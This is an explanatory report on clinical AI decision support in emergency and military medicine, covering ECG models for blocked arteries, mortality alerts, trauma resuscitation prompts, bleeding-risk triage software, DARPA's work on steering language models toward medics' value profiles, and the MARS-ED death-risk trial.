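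Guidelines require the ST segment to rise by at least 1 mm in two neighbouring leads. The minimum is higher in two of the chest leads, at 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men of 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men. A patient with symptoms who meets these criteria has a suspected ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), and the hospital calls out its catheter team at any hour.

Troponin is a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. Modern tests detect such small amounts that the results have become harder to interpret. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024), sepsis, kidney disease, heart failure and strenuous exercise can all raise troponin levels. Doctors therefore repeat the test to see whether the level is changing, which points to a new injury, or steady, which points to a chronic condition.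 Even a new injury counts as a heart attack only if the symptoms, the ECG or a scan also suggests that the muscle is short of oxygen. Troponin also takes time to rise, so only the ECG can reveal a blocked artery in the first few minutes, and a patient whose artery closed half an hour ago can still have a normal troponin result.

### Why the ECG rule fails

*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) explains why the ST-segment rule misses many blocked arteries. Soon after an artery closes, an enlarged T wave may be the only sign. None of the standard leads faces the back of the heart, so a blockage there may not raise the segment in any of them. The rule also doesn't apply to people whose traces already look abnormal because of a pacemaker, thickened heart muscle or a certain fault in how electrical signals travel through the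 heart. Among patients whose heart attack doesn't meet the rule, between a quarter and a third have an artery with little or no blood flow.

Those patients usually wait for their angiogram. *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that the delay is associated with twice the mortality. It also reports that in 15% to 25% of emergency call-outs for suspected STEMI, doctors find no artery responsible or find another cause for the raised ST segment. Some researchers therefore want doctors to look for any heart attack caused by a blocked artery, which they call an occlusion myocardial infarction, whether or not the ST segment is raised.

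### Learning from expert readings

Some doctors read ECGs much better than the rule does. Stephen Smith and Pendell Meyers, two American emergency physicians who specialise in the subject, read the test traces in Herman and colleagues' study without any clinical information. They recognised 73.0% of the patients with a blocked or critically narrowed artery, compared with 32.5% for the rule. They agreed with each other on 94% of the traces, so they were not just guessing. Researchers have tried to turn this skill into extra criteria, but Herman and colleagues say few doctors use them because they are complicated and readers may apply them differently.

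The Slovak company Powerful Medical took a different approach with its "Queen of Hearts" model. Its developers collected 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with suspected heart attacks. Each ECG had a label, "blocked artery" or "not", based on Smith and Meyers's readings and the angiogram results. The developers did not specify which features of the ECG mattered.

The model is a neural network that receives two and a half seconds of signal from each lead. Its first stage passes small filters along each lead to detect shapes. Successive layers combine simple shapes, such as a slope, into more complex ones, such as a T wave too broad for the spike before it. The second stage combines the findings from all 12 leads into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusted about 210,000 internal settings. Herman and colleagues then tested the model on 2,222 other patients.

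| | Queen of Hearts | Two experts | STEMI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.6% | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| False alarms | 111 | 77 | 41 |

Part of the model's lead over the experts may come from a lower threshold, since it also gave more false alarms. Its lead over the rule does not depend on a lower threshold. When the researchers raised the threshold until the model's specificity matched the rule's, the model still found 65.8% of the cases, twice as many as the rule did.

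The model also recognised 56 of the 132 cases that the experts missed and, judging from the published counts, missed only 19 that they had caught. It therefore did more than copy the experts who trained it, probably because the angiograms corrected some of their mistakes. But the definition of a case depended partly on treatment decisions, because an artery that was still open could count if doctors had treated it urgently. When the researchers counted only arteries with almost no flow, the model's positive predictive value fell from 78% to 49%.

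Queen of Hearts shows that a machine can learn the kind of tacit knowledge Polanyi described without anyone putting it into words, if the sensor records what the expert sees and someone labels thousands of examples. Most hospitals neither record what a triage nurse sees when a patient looks grey nor label examples of it.

### A test on 24,511 patients with chest pain

In the newest large test, published in August 2026, Lindow and colleagues applied the model to the first ECG of 24,511 people who came to five Swedish emergency departments with chest pain. Only 467 (1.9%) had a blocked artery.

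| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 52% | 99% | 51% |
| STEMI rule | 23% | 98% | 17% |
| Extended rules | 41% | 95% | 14% |
| Conventional ECG software | 32% | 98% | 26% |

The extended rules add signs that experts have managed to describe, including ones for blockages at the back of the heart and for traces that already look abnormal. These rules detected many more blocked arteries than the basic rule but more than doubled the false alarms. The network detected even more blockages, with fewer than half the basic rule's false alarms (237 against 504). Turning the experts' skill into measurements and cut-offs seems to lose much of it. However, a computer took all the measurements, and a careful human reader might have got better results from the same rules.

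More than half of the model's false alarms (133 of 237) were in patients having a heart attack without a complete blockage. Most of them would need an angiogram, but not immediately.

The sensitivity of 52% is well below the 80.6% of the earlier study, probably because Swedish ambulance crews take patients with obvious STEMI straight to the catheter laboratory, leaving the harder cases for the emergency department. Lowering the model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would not have helped much, as it would have found only 64% of the blocked arteries and raised 818 false alarms. In about a third of these patients, the model detected almost no sign of a blockage in the first trace, so a low score is not a reason to send a patient home.

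Two patients show how the methods can disagree. A 68-year-old woman had a large heart attack that both sets of rules missed. The conventional software attributed her ECG to a harmless variation, whereas the model scored it 0.93. A 62-year-old man met the ordinary STEMI rule, but the model scored his ECG 0.49, just below its threshold.

Lindow and colleagues compared the model with rules, but the Swedish doctors evidently did not follow the rules blindly. When patients met the STEMI rule without having a blocked artery, the doctors usually did not treat them as emergencies. Patients with a blocked artery whom the model would have flagged had an angiogram after a median of 2.8 hours, compared with 19 hours for those it would have missed, so the doctors probably suspected many of the same patients. Even so, only 21 of the 243 it would have flagged had an angiogram within 90 minutes, so an alert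 could still reduce delays. Smith, Meyers and Herman own shares in Powerful Medical and helped design the study, though the company did not decide which patients counted as having a blocked artery.

### What happens when doctors see the result

A US registry of 1,032 patients for whom hospitals had already called out the catheter team produced more impressive figures. Queen of Hearts would have recognised 92% of the true cases, against 71% with standard care, and reduced false call-outs from 41.8% to 7.9%. As *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* points out, these gains are modelled, because the researchers ran the software afterwards. The choice of patients also favours the software, because the registry includes doctors' false alarms but leaves out any that the software would have raised about patients for whom doctors had rightly not called the team. In Sweden, where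 the software read everybody's ECG, about half of its alarms were wrong.

A hospital in Busan, South Korea, showed its doctors the output of a different program, ECG Buddy, on alternate days in 2024. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* that the program recognised 96.7% of STEMIs and the doctors alone 68.3%, as judged by a panel of expert readers. The program raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 75.9% against 84.5%. On days when doctors could see its output, the average time from arrival to reopening the artery was 40 minutes instead of 47. The reduction was larger, about 15 minutes, for patients without typical symptoms. Deaths in hospital were about 17% in both groups. Admitted patients also went home four days sooner on the days when doctors saw the output. The seven-minute difference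 in treatment time is unlikely to explain this, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

A randomised trial in Taiwan gives better evidence on speed. Among its 43,234 patients, those who had a STEMI in the emergency department waited a median of 82 minutes for the balloon when software alerted the doctors and 96 minutes when it did not, a difference that can save heart muscle, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. But the software was designed to detect STEMI as usually defined, so the trial cannot show whether patients benefit when a model finds the blocked arteries that the rule misses. DIFOCCULT-3, a randomised trial of Queen of Hearts, should help to answer that question. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes a plan to enrol 6,000 patients at 18 Turkish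 sites and count deaths and readmissions after a year, with results due in 2026.

### An alert that predicted death

An ECG can also show signs of danger unrelated to a blocked artery. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a network that uses the trace to estimate a patient's risk of death. Their trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan, and randomised each patient to have the alert or not.

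The software sent an alert if the patient's risk score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. About 10% of emergency and ward patients scored that high. Within minutes, the doctor got a text message that warned of a high risk of death but did not recommend a treatment. Chin Lin, who led the study, said the team asked doctors to take the alert seriously and decide for themselves what to do (Merschel, 2023, *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*). The doctors gave flagged patients more intensive care.

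Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Nearly all of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, for whom the cardiologist Eric Topol puts it at 7 fewer deaths per 100. That would account for the overall difference of 0.7 percentage points if a tenth of the roughly 8,000 patients in each group had high-risk ECGs, since 7 fewer deaths per 100 of them would be about 56 fewer deaths. Lin said that patients who did not look very ill gained most, since doctors would have given the obviously sick intensive care anyway.

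The most quoted result is that deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. That is a difference of perhaps 17 deaths, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 44% to 99%. This difference accounts for less than a third of the lives saved in the high-risk group. The other patients saved would have died of something else, and Lin and colleagues found that a high score also predicted death from sepsis and cancer. So the alert seems to have worked as a general warning that a patient was sicker than they looked.

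Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist whom Merschel interviewed, suggested that the benefit might come more from the extra attention and testing than from the prediction. The alert would still have served its purpose, which is to draw attention to the right patients, but a simpler warning might have worked as well. The network's scores rose with heart rate and with an early warning score based on vital signs, so a similar score might have picked out many of the same people. A trial comparing the two kinds of alert could test this, but Lin and colleagues compared theirs only with usual care.

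The trial was large, but it is less directly relevant to emergency departments because all of the patients had been admitted to hospital through emergency or internal medicine departments, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. It supports using the alert to decide who needs closer monitoring or intensive care, but provides little evidence about whom to discharge. The benefit also depends on having an intensive care bed available. Other ECG-based alerts have not saved lives. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a randomised trial of software that detects a weak heart in hospital inpatients, found mortality of 4.3% with the software and 4.5% without it. Many of the researchers on the mortality trial may profit from sales of their system, which 14 military hospitals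 in Taiwan now use.

### Better treatment without better outcomes

RAPIDxAI, an Australian trial, tested software that gives advice on interpreting a raised troponin. Researchers randomly assigned six emergency departments in South Australia to use the software and six to continue usual care. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), the software estimated how likely a patient was to have a type 1 heart attack, which is caused by a ruptured deposit in an artery, rather than another kind of heart injury. It also gave a prognosis and recommended treatment.

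The main analysis covered 3,029 patients with a raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. Within six months, 26.0% of those at the hospitals with the software and 26.4% of the others had died of cardiovascular disease, had a heart attack or been readmitted unexpectedly with a cardiovascular problem. But doctors with the software treated patients differently. When the software classified a patient as not having had a type 1 heart attack, 5.2% had an angiogram, against 9.4% at the other hospitals. When it classified a patient as having had one, 82% received a statin, against 68%.

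The small number of patients affected may help explain why outcomes stayed the same. The software identified a type 1 heart attack in only 303 of the 1,568 patients at its hospitals. Fourteen more statin prescriptions per hundred of these patients would mean about 42 extra people taking a drug whose benefit builds up over years. The fall in angiograms would have spared about 53 people an invasive test, but the main outcome did not measure that benefit. Derek Chew, the senior researcher, concluded in Healio's *AI decision support tool did not improve outcomes among patients* (2024) that such software can improve diagnosis but needs careful integration into the health system before patients benefit. An exploratory analysis reported by Medicom left out the 165 patients with STEMI and found fewer cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks with the software (hazard ratio 0.81). This result is a reason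 to run another trial, but the researchers had changed both which patients they included and which outcome they measured.

### A faster rule that saved no time

A much simpler form of decision support is a schedule for repeating the troponin test. Under the 0/1-hour pathway, doctors measure troponin on arrival and again one hour later, and combine the results with their clinical assessment. The older pathway leaves three hours between tests. European guidelines recommended the faster pathway, and an early trial had encouraging results. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that in RAPID-TnT, an Australian trial, patients on the faster pathway spent an hour less in the emergency department, and 33.2% of them were admitted, compared with 45.5% on the slower one.

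PRESC1SE-MI, which *The Lancet* published in 2026, tested the one-hour pathway in ordinary practice at 20 hospitals in 11 countries. The hospitals started with the three-hour pathway and switched to the one-hour pathway at different times. Across 67,624 visits, 1.1% of patients on the one-hour pathway and 1.2% on the three-hour pathway died or had a new type 1 heart attack within 30 days, so the one-hour pathway was safe. The median stay was 309 minutes on both, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *PRESC1SE-MI and meta-analysis*. The researchers then combined the five available randomised trials, with 110,933 visits, and again found no shorter stays and no more direct discharges.

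They suggest that other steps delay patients, such as waiting for a specialist, admission paperwork or a bed. Suppose a man with chest pain arrives at noon, and his second troponin result is ready at 2 pm instead of 4 pm. If the doctor who has to decide on his care is busy until 4:30 pm, the patient leaves at the same time on either pathway. In the Australian departments in RAPID-TnT, the blood test may have been the slowest step.

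This may also explain why the Taiwanese STEMI alert did save time. A whole team starts work as soon as somebody recognises a blocked artery, so faster recognition brings faster treatment. A patient with a normal troponin usually just joins the others waiting to see a doctor. A hospital could find out which of its steps is slowest before paying for software to speed up any of them.

### What the ECG leaves out

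Doctors read an ECG together with the patient's story. For *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, researchers in Lausanne asked three cardiologists to judge difficult traces and told them to assume "a compatible clinical presentation". Without that assumption, a cardiologist could not reasonably say whether to call out the team.

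Lindow and colleagues' results show how much the patient's history matters. In their study, a positive result from Queen of Hearts multiplied the odds of a blocked artery by 53, and a negative one multiplied them by 0.48. The odds before the test come largely from talking to the patient and looking at them. The first and last rows of the table are invented, and the middle row is the average in the Swedish study.

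| Patient | Before the ECG | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young man, stabbing pain when he presses his ribs | 0.2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average patient with chest pain | 1.9% | 51% | 0.9% |
| Man of 60, grey and sweating, crushing pain down one arm | 20% | 93% | 11% |

The same alarm is probably false in the first man and almost certainly true in the last. A negative result is not reassuring for the man of 60, who still has about a one in nine chance of a blocked artery. The calculation assumes that the model works equally well in all three. Nobody has tested this, because the Swedish records did not describe the quality of the pain or how long it had lasted.

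Nyström and colleagues built a model from the same Swedish patients that added medical history and blood tests to the ECG. It reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for Queen of Hearts. The blood tests included troponin, so the gain does not come from the history alone, and the combined model cannot be used until the laboratory results are back.

The Swedish study would not have included the 68-year-old woman who has been "not right" since the morning, because she has no chest pain. Older people can have a heart attack with only weakness and breathlessness, and there is little evidence on how well these networks work for such patients. If her first ECG gets a low score but she looks grey and is getting more breathless, her physician has good reason to repeat it 15 minutes later.

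## Prompts in trauma resuscitation and triage after mass-casualty events

When a severely injured patient reaches hospital, half a dozen people may work on them at once. The team largely agrees that they need to make sure the airway is open, stop the bleeding and examine the patient's back, but doing all of it in the right order within minutes is hard. Developers can program these agreed steps. A medic alone with several casualties after an explosion also has to decide whom to treat first, and experienced people can disagree about that even when they agree on every fact about the casualties. For these decisions, the US defence research agency DARPA has funded software that imitates the priorities of a trusted expert.

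### A screen in the trauma bay

An expert panel in the Australian state of Victoria concluded that a quarter of trauma deaths there were preventable, and that more errors occurred in the emergency department than at any other stage of care. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Algorithm-Based Decision Support System Guides Trauma Staff During Initial Treatment* (2021), these findings led the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne to build a system that prompts the trauma team on what to do next. Staff reviewed several hundred published protocols and agreed on more than 40 for the software.

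Each protocol starts when a particular condition is met and consists of a series of yes-or-no questions. The hospital's monitors supply pulse, blood pressure, oxygen saturation, temperature and, if the patient has a breathing tube, exhaled carbon dioxide. A nurse enters what the monitors cannot measure, such as the patient's level of consciousness, and records each treatment as the team gives it.

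Suppose a motorcyclist arrives with a blood pressure of 82. That reading starts the protocol for shock, in which too little blood reaches the organs. A large wall screen prompts the team to control any visible bleeding, give blood, and check for air or blood trapped in the chest. When the nurse records a completed step, the software moves to the next branch. Dozens of protocols can run at once, so the screen lists their prompts in order of urgency. If the team ignores a prompt, a menu appears for recording the reason, so that skipping the step is a deliberate choice.

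### What the Melbourne trial found

In *Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support*, Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues (2011) compared severely injured adults randomised to trauma bays with or without computer prompts. Between January 2006 and February 2008, two of the hospital's four bays showed the prompts. The researchers also had recordings of 300 patients treated before the trial.

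| | Before the trial | Usual care | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 436 | 435 |
| Errors per patient, first 30 minutes | 2.53 | 2.30 | 2.13 |
| Errors in managing shock, per patient | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The randomised comparison, between the last two columns, shows 0.17 fewer errors per patient with prompts, or about one fewer for every six patients (P = 0.04). The often-quoted rise in error-free resuscitations, from 16.0% to 21.8%, is a comparison with the earlier patients. Even with prompts, nearly four in five resuscitations included at least one error. The pace helps to explain why, since the team faced a critical decision every 72 seconds.

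Reviewers watched video overlaid with the patient's vital signs and counted each departure from the protocols as an error. In *Challenges to Real-Time Decision Support in Health Care*, Fitzgerald, Farrow and colleagues explain that the investigators first defined when each procedure started and ended and when each decision was due, so that reviewers did not have to rely on their own opinion of good care. But the same protocols generated the prompts, so teams in two of the bays could see the standard on the wall as they worked. The trial therefore shows that prompts made teams follow the protocols slightly more closely, but whether this helped patients depends on how good the protocols were.

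There is some evidence that the prompts benefited patients. Aspiration pneumonia, a lung infection caused by inhaling vomit or other material, affected 2.5% of patients treated with prompts and 5.3% of those treated without. That is about 11 patients against 23, and the difference could easily be due to chance, since the P value was 0.046 and this was one of several complications measured. The evidence for a reduction in blood transfusion is stronger (P < 0.001). AHRQ PSNet links that reduction to the prompts' effect on the use of pressure dressings, which stop blood loss at the wound.

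The prompts' effect on deaths is unknown. The trial aimed to show that fewer errors would mean fewer deaths (ISRCTN, *Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support*), but the published summary of results covers only errors and complications. The trial was also too small to settle the question. If 10% of patients with usual care died, a trial of this size could reliably detect a difference only if the prompts cut deaths by roughly half.

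The true effect on errors may be larger than 0.17 per patient, because staff who worked in both kinds of bay would have remembered some of the prompts when there was no screen. That would have improved usual care too. Errors did fall between the earlier patients and the usual-care group, although that could be chance (P = 0.21).

The Melbourne prompts deal mostly with lapses of attention, which Kahneman and Klein expected software to help with, although their reasoning implies that software should help least during a resuscitation. An experienced surgeon knows that somebody must examine the patient's back but can still forget while attending to the chest. Such omissions are common. *Decision support by machine learning systems for acute management* cites a finding that staff in established trauma centres followed their protocols only 53% of the time.

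In November 2008 the hospital's ethics committee made the system mandatory for all major trauma patients, and by 2018 staff had used it in 35,000 resuscitations. According to Deakin University, Mark Fitzgerald, who led the trial, reported a 21% reduction in errors of omission. In the trial, total errors were 7% lower than with usual care and 16% lower than before the system. The 21% covers only omissions, so it can be consistent with the figures for total errors, but the randomised comparison with usual care is the most reliable guide to what another hospital should expect.

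### A bleeding score from three vital signs

The US Army developed an Android app, APPRAISE-HRI, for combat medics, who have no nurse to enter data. It estimates the risk that an injured person is bleeding seriously. The app receives heart rate and systolic and diastolic blood pressure from a portable monitor. It discards unreliable readings, combines the rest in a linear regression (a weighted sum) and shows a risk level of I, II or III, which it updates every minute.

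Its developers built it from 540 hours of recordings from 1,659 trauma patients (*APPRAISE-HRI*, 2023). They counted a patient as bleeding if the records documented a bleeding injury and the patient received at least one unit of red blood cells within 24 hours of admission. As with sepsis, the label depends partly on treatment, so a patient who bled to death before a transfusion would not have been counted as bleeding.

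The validation used 5,895 other patients, whose vital signs were recorded during transport to eight medical centres and in one emergency department. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summary, reprinted by Innolitics, gives the first risk level the app assigned to each patient.

| Risk level | Bleeding | Not bleeding | Share bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low) | 25 | 1,347 | 1.8% |
| II (average) | 257 | 3,631 | 6.6% |
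| III (high) | 261 | 374 | 41% |

An independent statistician did the analysis using blinded data, according to MRDC's *APPRAISE Lands Publication in New England's Top Medical Journal* (2025). Level III multiplied the odds of bleeding by 6.88, and level I multiplied them by 0.18. If 30% of the casualties in an explosion were bleeding (an invented figure), a casualty at level III would have a 75% chance of bleeding and one at level I a 7% chance.

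The app separates patients well given how little information it uses, but more than half of the bleeding patients were at level I or II. Young, fit people can maintain their blood pressure until they have lost a lot of blood, so a medic who sees a soaked trouser leg should not wait for the number to change. Performance was consistent across ages and sites, but not for identifying bleeding in people with penetrating wounds, mainly because there were few of them. This is the least certain result and the one that matters most to soldiers, because bullets and fragments cause such wounds.

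The FDA cleared APPRAISE-HRI in April 2024. It was the first system the agency had cleared for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties, according to the U.S. Army's *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties*. Clearance means the FDA found it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The validation used stored data and nobody acted on the scores, so it cannot show whether using the system would save lives. The Army expects the system to be most useful when evacuation is delayed and medics must choose whom to send first.

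It is approved to inform a medic and is "not intended to diagnose or direct treatment", which may limit its effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested two kinds of AI support for time-critical trauma decisions. Participants who received both a synthesis of the information and a recommendation made correct decisions more often than those without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The synthesis alone did not significantly improve decisions. A risk level is closer to a synthesis, so a medic still has to decide what to do.

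### When experts disagree about priorities

A mass-casualty event produces more casualties than the available people and supplies can treat. In *Limitations of Triage in Military Mass Casualty Response* (2024), Rush, Lauria and colleagues describe such events in combat as "fundamentally chaotic", and they suspected that formal triage systems were too complex and too little practised to work under those conditions. More practice would not remove every disagreement. Phillips, Tanaka and Woods of Soar Technology note that experts may differ even on whether a best set of decisions exists.

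DARPA's In the Moment programme began with these disagreements. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme's manager, Turek (2024), describes the goal as software for battlefield triage that shares the "key decision-making attributes" of trusted humans. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines an attribute as something other than competence that shapes how an expert makes a hard decision. Examples are the expert's values, how much information they want before acting, and how they handle uncertainty. DARPA has no fixed list of attributes, treats the choice of them as a research question, and judges them by whether they predict trust.

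Researchers measure an attribute by giving experts scenarios in which it should affect the choice. For example, they ask medics whether they would treat an injured attacker or the victim first. A medic who still chooses the victim when the attacker's wounds are somewhat worse gives more weight to blame than one who switches to the attacker. They then give the software the same scenarios. DARPA's plan, quoted by Defence Connect, was to place the software's answers within the distribution of the human answers and score how closely they match.

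### Steering a language model

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) used the simplest method, telling the model what to value. Each test scenario had several possible answers, and the scenario writers labelled each answer with the attributes it expressed. The six attributes included fairness, risk aversion and adherence to protocol. A prompt defined an attribute and asked the model to decide as someone high or low in it would. The researchers combined answers from repeated runs to reduce the effect of chance. Prompted models matched the labels much more often than unprompted ones, which had default biases.

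A prompt can push a model towards "high" or "low" on an attribute but is poor at producing levels in between. Kitware (2025), the company that developed much of the programme's software, says earlier methods lacked fine control and were affected by the models' built-in biases. In its newer method, the language model is given a few scored examples and only estimates how strongly each available option expresses each attribute, comparing the options with one another. A simple calculation then picks the option closest to the expert's profile.

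In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), this method matched target profiles better than prompting did, and it was about as accurate for low targets as for high ones. The separation also makes mistakes easier to find, because a person can check whether the model scored an option wrongly or the profile was wrong. These tests used language models much weaker than current ones, which may have less difficulty with prompts.

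### Two medics and two casualties

After an explosion, a medic is kneeling beside a man who is short of breath. A tourniquet has stopped the bleeding from his thigh. Someone behind a wall across open ground was shouting but has gone quiet. There is nobody else to send, so the medic must choose between staying with the man and crossing to the wall.

Two attributes from the programme are relevant to this choice: how far a medic prioritises searching for more casualties over treating those already found, and how far they prioritise their own safety. The scores below, for two medics called Hall and Reyes, are all invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

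| | Searching | Own safety |
|---|---|---|
| Option: stay with the man | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Option: cross to the wall | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hall's profile | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reyes's profile | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The software adds up the gaps between each option and the profile, then selects the option with the smaller total. For Hall, the total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for crossing and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 for staying, so software matched to Hall selects crossing. For Reyes, the total is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 for crossing and 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for staying, so software matched to Reyes selects staying.

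Both choices are defensible. The silent person may have a blocked airway that a medic could clear in seconds. But Reyes knows that the man in front of him is in trouble and knows almost nothing about the other casualty. A medic who is shot while crossing also can't help either of them.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example that is harder to defend. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. An unsteered model prioritised the thief because his injuries were worse. When the researchers steered the model towards "moral desert", it prioritised the other person, citing their greater "moral merit".

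### Do medics delegate to software that matches them?

The programme's main evidence comes from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They recruited 75 military participants, most of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. They measured each participant on four attributes: searching or staying, personal safety, favouring members of one's own unit, and favouring patients who were not to blame for the situation. Each participant then read decisions from software aligned with their profile, software misaligned with it, and an unsteered baseline, and rated how much they trusted each.

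Closer alignment was associated with higher trust, but the correlation was only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The result for delegation looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, they chose the aligned software in 85% of decisions.

The 85% comes from a forced choice, which shows which program a medic prefers but not whether the medic would hand over the decision at all. McVay and colleagues also report that the aligned and baseline software differed from each other by more than the human participants did. The baseline may have behaved unlike any medic, in which case participants might have preferred software matched to almost any colleague. The researchers could isolate the value of a personal match by offering each participant a choice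 between software with their own profile and software with an average medic's profile.

A British trial in October 2025 used the same methods, with scenarios on a desktop and in virtual reality. Participants decided whether to delegate to a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory. Hiding this was sensible in an experiment because it separates agreement with the decisions from feelings about machines. A medic in the field would know they were dealing with AI, and might hold it to a different standard. When Dstl described the trial in March 2026, the results had not yet been analysed.

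### Does a match make the choice right?

Software that copies an expert perfectly also copies the expert's mistakes and prejudices. DARPA replies that the programme deals only with difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, and leaves out tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. If no answer is correct, the objection that matching an expert doesn't prove a decision correct is much weaker.

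This works fairly well for Hall and Reyes, but disagreement alone does not show that a question has no right answer. Experts may disagree because none of them has learned how such cases turn out. There is a fact about how often a casualty who goes quiet can still be saved, and records of past events might establish it. If a programme's success is measured by trust, the results cannot show when the medics whose judgements it matches are wrong about such facts.

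Some attributes are also easier to defend than others. Bobier and Hurst (2024), in *Battlefield Triage*, say that choosing patients by nationality would clearly be unethical outside the military. In battle, they see a moral tragedy in which no decision is free of blame. Trusted medics may favour their own unit, but that does not mean software should offer this as a setting. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that somebody has to decide which attributes a model may be steered towards. A high alignment score does not show which attributes are acceptable. In the Moment gave that question to qualified people by setting aside a whole area of work for legal, moral and ethical expertise.

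Not everyone wants software that shares their leanings. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with people about who should receive a donated kidney. Some participants suspected that being parents made them favour patients with children, and they hoped AI would be more objective. Software matched to their choices would have preserved the preference they distrusted.

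The best argument for the programme is that, as DARPA points out, novices often face these decisions when no leader or technical expert is available. A frightened 20-year-old with basic training might do better with even an imperfect imitation of a respected senior medic than alone. Nobody has yet compared casualty outcomes under those two options.

### What the profile leaves out

Reyes may have stayed for a reason unrelated to caution, such as seeing that one side of the man's chest had stopped moving, a sign of trapped air that can kill within minutes. The software would record a low score for searching. If the next man were breathing comfortably, Reyes would cross to the wall, but software built on his profile would recommend staying.

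DARPA's definition assumes that researchers can separate an expert's priorities from their competence. The scenarios help separate the two by giving every participant the same facts, so differences in what people notice cannot affect the answers. This is a reasonable way to measure values, but it excludes the tacit knowledge that makes people trust the expert. A medic may trust a senior colleague mainly for noticing what others miss, and an attribute profile does not record that ability.

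McVay and colleagues partly answered this by putting participants in a virtual-reality emergency with more freedom to act. The earlier attribute scores predicted whom people treated first, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat, so the profiles describe something more stable than a habit of answering written questions. But a virtual casualty has only the signs that its designers included, and these might not include the one that mattered to Reyes. Matched software could use a menu like the one in the Melbourne system to ask experts for a reason whenever they rejected its choice. Developers could then see which rejections reflected different values and which came from something the expert had noticed.

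This matters more as the human role shrinks. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025 and aims to delegate decisions with the human "off the loop", meaning that nobody reviews each decision. This phase also extends the work to cybersecurity. Legal responsibility for such decisions is a separate problem.

### Finding casualties with remote sensors

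Software working without a medic also needs another way to get information about the patient. In Melbourne, a nurse typed in whatever the monitors could not measure. Competitors in DARPA's three-year Triage Challenge are trying to collect some of this information from a distance. Medics now examine every casualty by hand in the first round of sorting, and DARPA (2026) wants to use sensors so that they examine only the priority casualties by hand.

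DARPA (2025) reported that ground robots and medics identified and assessed casualties together in real time at the second event, which ended in October 2025. This shows that the robots can contribute to a search under difficult conditions, but a medic would need to know how many people they missed and how often they misjudged an injury. The rate of missed casualties matters most, because triage software cannot prioritise a person the sensors have not found. DARPA scheduled the finals for November 2026.

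## A death-risk score tested against doctors' intuition

Researchers at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands ran a randomised trial, MARS-ED, to test whether software could predict death better than emergency doctors, and whether the doctors would act on its prediction. The software used only the patient's blood results, age and sex. The doctors it was compared with had usually seen the blood results too, and had questioned and examined the patient in the two hours since arrival. The software predicted deaths better, but doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they saw.

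### What the score uses

RISKINDEX is machine-learning software that estimates the risk that an emergency patient will die of any cause within 31 days. It needs at least four routine laboratory results from the first two hours of the visit, most commonly measures of kidney function, inflammation, blood cells, salts, sugar and liver enzymes. It takes these results directly from the laboratory system and produces a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning higher risk. It does not use the patient's pulse, complaint, medical history or physical examination findings.

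Ordinary blood tests are quite informative about a patient's risk of death. Rockwood (2026, *Evaluation of the FI-Lab, a laboratory-based, automated frailty index for acute care*) reports that, in records from emergency departments in Boston and London, an index of 25 common tests was more strongly associated with death within a year than NEWS was. The Maastricht group had already compared machine learning with internal medicine physicians on emergency patients with sepsis (van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues, 2021, *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*). The software outperformed the physicians, according to the registration entry for the MARS-ED trial, reproduced in Veeva's *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*. But that comparison used past cases, so it could not show what doctors would do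 with the score.

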